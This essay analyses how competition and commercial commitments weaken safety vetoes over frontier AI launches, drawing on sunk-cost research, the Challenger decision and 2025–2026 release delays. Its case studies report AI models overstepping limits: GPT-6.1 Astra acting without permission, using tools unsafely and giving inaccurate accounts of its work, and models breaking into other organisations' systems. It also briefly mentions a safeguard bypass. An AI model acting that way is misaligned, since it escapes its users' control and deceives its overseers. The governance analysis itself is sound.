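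The argument works for one company whose rival is reckless, but it fails when two companies use it about each other. Suppose both have an unreleased model like this one, and each expects the other to launch. Each correctly calculates that launching would add $200 million of harm and that waiting would lose it $420 million in profit, so both launch. Together they cause $2.2 billion of harm. If both had waited, and the delay had let them fix the danger, they would have lost $840 million in profit between them and prevented all of that harm.

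OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps, because two companies can't each be stricter than the other on the same measure. But one may protect better against biological weapons and the other against cyberattacks, so both could claim to be stricter. The requirement also has less effect if the rival's policy doesn't include it. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 90%. OpenAI could drop to 92%. The rival could then point to OpenAI's change and drop to 80%, which would let OpenAI drop to 82%.

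In June 2026 Anthropic made a public argument of this type. The American government had given it verbal evidence of a possible way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards and, citing national security, ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, days after releasing them. Keegan reported that Anthropic played down the weakness and said other major models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could be vulnerable to the same technique. This may have been true, and it is relevant to how much harm the order would prevent. But it would be a poor reason to leave the weakness in place, especially if OpenAI could say the same about Fable.

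### Moving a launch date forward

To keep a rival's announcement from shortening its review, the company can let any executive responsible for the launch move the date later but require the veto body's written consent to move it earlier. If the body doesn't answer, the old date stands. A delay doesn't need consent because it can't shorten a test, but it may cost money, so finance should still enter the cost in the commitment register.

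Suppose the company is using the 30-day review window from the earlier schedule and plans to launch on day 35. On day 12 a rival announces a launch for day 26, and the sales team asks to launch on day 24. The review needs at least 25 days, so the veto body should refuse. It could agree to aim for day 26 if the launch team prepares while testing continues. That would use all five days of slack and bring some spending forward, so the launch should move back to day 35 as soon as any test overruns. Nobody should announce day 26 in the meantime.

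For GPT-5.2, a rule like this would have required the safety reviewers' consent before OpenAI moved the launch up from late December. It wouldn't have helped the employees who wanted a better model, because their request was unrelated to the safety review, though executives could have granted it without asking anybody.

The veto body also needs a rule for claims that a rival has already created the danger. The person making the claim should name the rival's model and version, say who can use it, and show results from the same tests on both models. The company's safety testers should run those tests, with similar effort on each. High scores on a public leaderboard aren't enough, because they show a model's capability rather than weak safeguards. An announcement is even weaker evidence, because the rival's own reviewers might block the release, so the body should ignore any claim about a model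 that the public can't yet use.

The claim should also state how much of the harm the rival's model already makes possible. If that model provides half of the dangerous help, the company is still responsible for the other half. The claim should expire, perhaps after 30 days, because rivals fix and withdraw models. A company that had relaxed its safeguards in June because of Fable 5 would have lost its justification within days.

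These demands will sometimes stop a company from using a correct marginal-risk argument. Testing a rival's model properly may take two weeks, and the rival's terms of service may forbid some of the tests. The veto body can start the comparison when a rival launches, before anyone asks to relax a safeguard, so that the results are ready if someone does.

### Agreeing to wait together

If both companies waited, neither would lose customers to the other during the delay. In the example at the start of this section, the daily cost would stay at $10 million and the threshold would fall from 35% back to 21%. Each veto body could judge its own model with much less pressure from the other company's schedule.

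*Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes a way for AI developers to pause together. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They resume only when they have adequate safeguards. Someone needs to check that every developer has paused, because a company that secretly continues gains more when its rivals really do stop.

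In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies endorsed a joint slowdown. In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. A few days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Like the earlier commitments, the accord is voluntary.

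None of these pledges commits a company to wait if its rival waits, so they don't yet reduce the commercial loss from a veto. If two companies did agree to a joint delay, they would need someone to confirm that both were observing it, and an evaluator inside each could do that. Evaluators could also check a claim that a rival's safeguards are weaker. But an evaluator who works inside two competitors will learn both launch dates, and shouldn't tell either company the other's.

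This is partly a matter of antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell as illegal without considering its benefits. Good intentions may not help even when a court looks more closely. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

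If two AI companies agreed to hold back new models until March for safety reasons, customers would have trouble telling the pause from a cartel. Their suspicion would be fair, because companies that agree not to release better models can keep selling the old ones and put off some of their spending.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the kinds of cooperation that companies might want, from joint safety tests and reports of near-misses to a pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. He says the main legal concerns include limits on output, divided markets and the exchange of sensitive information. He argues that even a mistaken fear of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating. Anthropic asked for official guidance on what the law allows in 2024. The government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors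 lasted from 2000 until that same year. Felstead proposes new guidance and legal safe harbours for safety work.

The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to. Sharing a method for testing biological dangers is the least risky because it restricts nobody's sales. A common standard of 30 working days of review for every model is riskier, though each company would still choose its own launch date. Agreeing on launch dates would be the riskiest. A company that waits on its own, as Anthropic has with its recent releases, avoids the problem because it makes no agreement. Rivals can also jointly ask Congress for a minimum review period, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. If Congress passed one, every company would have to wait, and none would need a private agreement.

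## Deciding after a failed review when commitments are already in place

No company has promised to wait for its rivals, so a veto body that gets a bad result has to decide alone. Suppose Model X fails its review nine days before launch, and the veto body meets the next morning. The company has already announced the date, signed two distributors and begun moving its largest customers to the new model. Missing the date would cost $600 million, plus $10 million a day in lost profit.

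Whoever prepares that meeting can still improve the decision a lot by taking the sunk costs out of the papers, stating who has to prove what, listing the options between launching and stopping, and bringing in someone who made none of the commitments.

### Taking sunk costs out of the papers

The launch team's paper will probably begin with what the company has already spent on training, advertising and two years of work. A finance officer from outside the team should delete this and keep only the costs that the decision can still change, including the contract penalties. The paper can then open with the question of whether the company would launch next week if it had acquired Model X this morning, with these test results and these contracts.

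The classic evidence that sunk costs influence people is Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one experiment, 48 people imagined running a company that had completed 90% of a project to develop a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of these, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget on finishing the plane. Another 60 people read that the company had not started, and only ten of them chose to spend the same amount on such a plane.

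Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They sold theatre season tickets to 60 people and gave discounts to some of them at random. In the first half of the season, those who paid the full $15 went to 4.1 plays on average, and those with discounts went to about 3.3. There was no clear difference in the second half.

The plane experiment has a flaw, because a project that is 90% complete is also more likely to work. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) varied progress and spending separately, they found that only progress affected people's choices. Later tests of sunk costs have given mixed results. The Many Labs project (2014) asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather, and those who imagined having paid for the ticket were somewhat keener to go than those who imagined getting it free. But Daniel Friedman and colleagues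 (2007) found only small and erratic effects in a computer game where players paid to search for treasure.

Deleting the sunk costs takes an hour, so it is worth doing even if the effect is small. It doesn't change the $600 million, which is a real cost of delay that even a perfectly rational body would count.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the company decided in March that Model X could go beyond its authorized task in no more than 1% of tests. The testers run 2,000 tasks and it does so in 26 of them, or 1.3%. With that sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.9%. Because that range includes 1%, the safety team can't show that the model breaks the limit, and the launch team can't show that the model meets it. Whether the company launches or delays therefore depends on which team has the burden of proof.

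The agenda should therefore state that Model X will not be released unless the launch team shows that the model meets the March standard. The body should vote on whether to release the model, not on whether to block it, so that a tied vote or an unfinished test means no launch. The team doesn't have to prove that the model is harmless, which would be impossible. If the model's true rate were 0.8%, the team could typically show that it met the limit in about 7,600 tasks.

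The cost comparison used so far puts the burden on the testers, who must find at least a 51% chance of averting the harm once commitments reach $600 million. A company can avoid this by applying its safety standard first and comparing costs only among the options that pass.

#### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA about the next morning's launch of Challenger. They feared that the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, would fail in the cold, and advised against launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers attacked their reasoning. Thiokol asked for a break, during which its senior managers overruled the engineers. The company then recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after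 lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. The engineers couldn't meet the reversed standard because their evidence was mixed. Seals had been damaged on the 53°F flight, but also on one at 75°F. Under the normal rule, that uncertainty would have been a reason to wait for a warmer day.

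*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reversal to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. Each flight that survived damaged seals also made the next approval easier. Following the sociologist Diane Vaughan, the paper argues that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe. The presidential commission put more weight on commercial pressure and concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to satisfy a major customer. Both explanations could be true, and a written rule about who has to prove what would have helped in either case.

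Barkett and colleagues believe that the burden of proof has shifted in the same way at AI developers, but they don't show it happening in a particular release decision. The disasters they describe show how such a shift works but, as they acknowledge, not how often it ends badly. Their advice is still sound. Staff should put safety objections in writing, managers should have to answer in writing, and unresolved objections should go to someone outside the chain of command of the people who want to launch.

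### Options between launching and stopping

In this invented example, the testers put the chance of a $2 billion harm at 40% if Model X launches as it is. A six-week delay would give enough time to remove the danger but would cost $1.02 billion. The launch team may present the decision as a choice between launching and losing that money. The veto body should ask for options between launching the model as it is and delaying for the full six weeks.

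| Option | Commercial cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everything on time | $0 | 40% | $800m | $800m |
| Launch on time without the risky feature | $176m | 10% | $200m | $376m |
| Offer an older approved model on launch day and Model X six weeks later | $410m | 0% | $0 | $410m |
| Launch Model X six weeks late and offer nothing in the meantime | $1,020m | 0% | $0 | $1,020m |
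| Cancel Model X and wait six months for its successor | $2,400m | 0% | $0 | $2,400m |

A body that sees only the first and fourth options will launch everything, because launching would cost $800 million and the alternative $1.02 billion. Either of the two middle options would cost about half as much as launching. Withholding the feature looks slightly cheaper than offering the older model, but only while the remaining chance of harm is below 11.7%, and few testers can tell 10% from 12%. If the version without the feature doesn't meet the safety standard, the body should reject it regardless of cost.

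Both middle options need preparation. Red-teamers have to check that users can't switch the missing feature back on. In the earlier schedule they needed eight working days for a first attack, which don't fit in nine calendar days. The older model has to be running already, with enough chips to serve the new customers. OpenAI had this kind of fallback for GPT-4o, and Microsoft could withhold Recall because the computers worked without it. The testers should know which fallbacks exist before the review begins.

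### Somebody who didn't make the promises

An executive who told a distributor to expect the model in May has a reputation to protect as well as the company's money. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested how being responsible for an earlier decision affects a later one. He asked 240 business students to play a financial officer at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the other half read that an earlier officer had chosen. All the students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

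Students who had made the first choice themselves, and then learned that it had gone badly, gave that division about $13 million of the new money. Students gave it about $9.4 million when someone else had made the bad choice.

Staw's experiment had no right answer, since a division in trouble might need more research money. J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek (1993) also found little sign of the effect Staw reported when they ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, including decisions about advertising and product design.

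William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin studied something closer to a launch decision in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997). Managers in their study decided whether to introduce a product, saw poor early results, and then decided whether to keep it on the market. Many kept it, and giving them better information for the second decision did little to change this, which suggests that cleaning up the decision papers won't be enough. Committing the managers beforehand to a rule for when to stop worked better, as did giving the second decision to somebody new.

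Some evidence also comes from real companies. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. The new managers may have seen the loans more clearly, but they could also blame their predecessors for the losses, so some may have written off too much. A new decision-maker at an AI company could be too quick to cancel a launch for the same reason.

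A newcomer also inherits the penalties. Replacing the decision-maker removes the embarrassment of breaking a promise, but the company still owes the $600 million.

The new decision-maker could be a board member or a reserve member of the veto body who didn't countersign the launch date and has no bonus that depends on it. She should follow the tests from the start of the review, because she couldn't learn enough about the model overnight. At the meeting, she should record whether the model meets the safety standard before she sees the table of costs. If the chief executive both announces launch dates and makes the final decision on release, he would have to agree in advance to give up that decision when a review fails.

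### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, one day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

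Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't identify them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Without knowing which tests she meant, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

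The fault came with an improvement that customers wanted. The model was less likely to give up on a hard task, but OpenAI found it difficult to keep that persistence within safe limits. Customers also want an accurate account of what an agent has done with their files, so a release would have brought complaints as well as danger. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by holding the model back.

The public accounts don't identify who made the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. The October date seems to have been an internal target, and the coverage mentions no customer with a contract for the model. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost sales. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released at the beginning of September, and OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol in place of the shelved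 model.

AFP called the decision a cancellation, and Beaumont called it a delay. The descriptions differ because, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains, OpenAI dropped this release but is still refining the underlying model, which may become part of a later version of GPT-6. Of the choices in the options table, OpenAI took the later date but didn't name one.

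The developer conference made the timing awkward but probably did little extra damage. OpenAI had other things to present, and since the model was due in October, nobody had been told to expect it on stage. The announcement would have done much more damage if it had come a day after the conference and Sam Altman had promised the model in his speech.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that it was the model's release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, wrote that it was pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

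In the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model "from November to January". The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. No security incident had prompted the decision.

Johnson's article seems to have merged the first delay with two others that the essay describes separately. The six weeks apply only to pretraining. In the other two cases, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing.

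Anthropic disclosed in its public filing of 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches argues convincingly that this was the same delay. If so, Anthropic made the decision before the share sale, and investors who bought on 19 November could already have read about it.

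This also makes the share price a poor guide to the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the delay was already known by then, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

The main drawback is a later model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Some of the time may not be lost, since the company is using it for work it would have had to do anyway. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether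 Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic never published the original start date.

Amodei wrote that "we" decided, without saying who made the decision. No outside contract depended on pretraining starting in November, so there were few commitments to break. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling its existing models and launched two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

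The pause in general releases would be better evidence about vetoes, because customers may have been waiting for those models. But Amodei's description doesn't include a model, date or contract, so outsiders can't work out what the pause cost.

Anthropic has accepted longer delays. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead. The first delay may have set the company back the most, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, but Anthropic had hardly any customers to disappoint then. Its losses from these delays came from forgone sales and influence (*c* × *d* in the formula) rather than from broken promises.

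### OpenAI's open-weight model

In March 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, within months. On 10 June he delayed the release from June to later in the summer to improve the product, telling followers on X that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July he again postponed the release, by then planned for the following week, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He didn't know how long this would take.

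His reason was that nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The same test result therefore justifies a longer delay than it would for a model the company can switch off.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date. It also published tests in which its researchers had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework.

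Altman announced both postponements, but OpenAI didn't say whether he, the Safety Advisory Group or someone else had requested them. The direct cost was small because the models were free. Some developers may have chosen a rival, such as Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the day of the second postponement. OpenAI offered no open-weight substitute, though it launched ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web, in the week it had planned to release the models.

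When Altman postponed the model in June, he promised it "later this summer" instead of on a specific date, so the release on 5 August still kept that promise.

### Whether these delays refute the argument

These cases disprove the claim that no AI developer will ever accept a costly delay for safety. Two of the most competitive companies in the world held back important models, one just before a conference and the other around the largest share sale on record. A sceptic could go further and say that the cases also disprove the claim that commitments disable vetoes.

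These delays are a weak test of the claim that commitments disable vetoes, because the companies had made so few commitments. GPT-6.1 Astra had an internal target, the open-weight model had a loose public window and no price, and Anthropic's pretraining run had no customers. Even if the claim is true, we should still see delays like these. Recall is a better counterexample because Microsoft withdrew it five days before its announced release date, but the computers it was meant for still went on sale.

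The companies were also under unusual scrutiny. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. After those disclosures, releasing an agent that ignored its limits could have driven away OpenAI's customers and invited regulation. That reduces what a company loses by vetoing a release, and OpenAI may even have gained by vetoing GPT-6.1 Astra. Scrutiny doesn't explain the open-weight postponements, which came a year earlier, or the six months that Anthropic held back the first Claude.

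It is also unclear whether anyone used a veto against an executive who wanted to go ahead. Altman and Amodei announced their companies' delays themselves, and a company's safety chief explained the third delay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A chief executive's decision to wait doesn't show that a safety committee could have forced him to.

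The largest problem is that outsiders see the delays but rarely see the launches that should have been delayed. Suppose 100 models are dangerous, and half have heavy commitments by the time they fail review. If commitments make no difference, veto bodies might block 40 models in each half. If commitments disable vetoes, they might block 40 of the models with light commitments and only five of the others. Someone who counted only the blocked models would find 80 in the first case and 45 in the second, and couldn't tell from either total whether commitments had disabled vetoes.

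The mix of light and heavy commitments among blocked models depends on whether commitments disable vetoes. If they do, three blocked models picked at random would all have light commitments about 70% of the time. If they don't, that would happen 12.5% of the time. On these invented figures, the three cases favour the claim by more than five to one. But if only ten of the 100 models had heavy commitments, the ratio would fall to about 1.3 to one, and the cases would be very weak evidence. Companies may also announce the delays that make them look responsible and keep quiet about the rest, so the three may not be a random sample.

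The informative cases would be models that failed a review when there were already large commercial commitments, and launched anyway. Their files would contain a normal sign-off, perhaps with the test results interpreted generously. Investigators found the equivalent records for Challenger and the 737 MAX only after people had died and the government could demand the documents.
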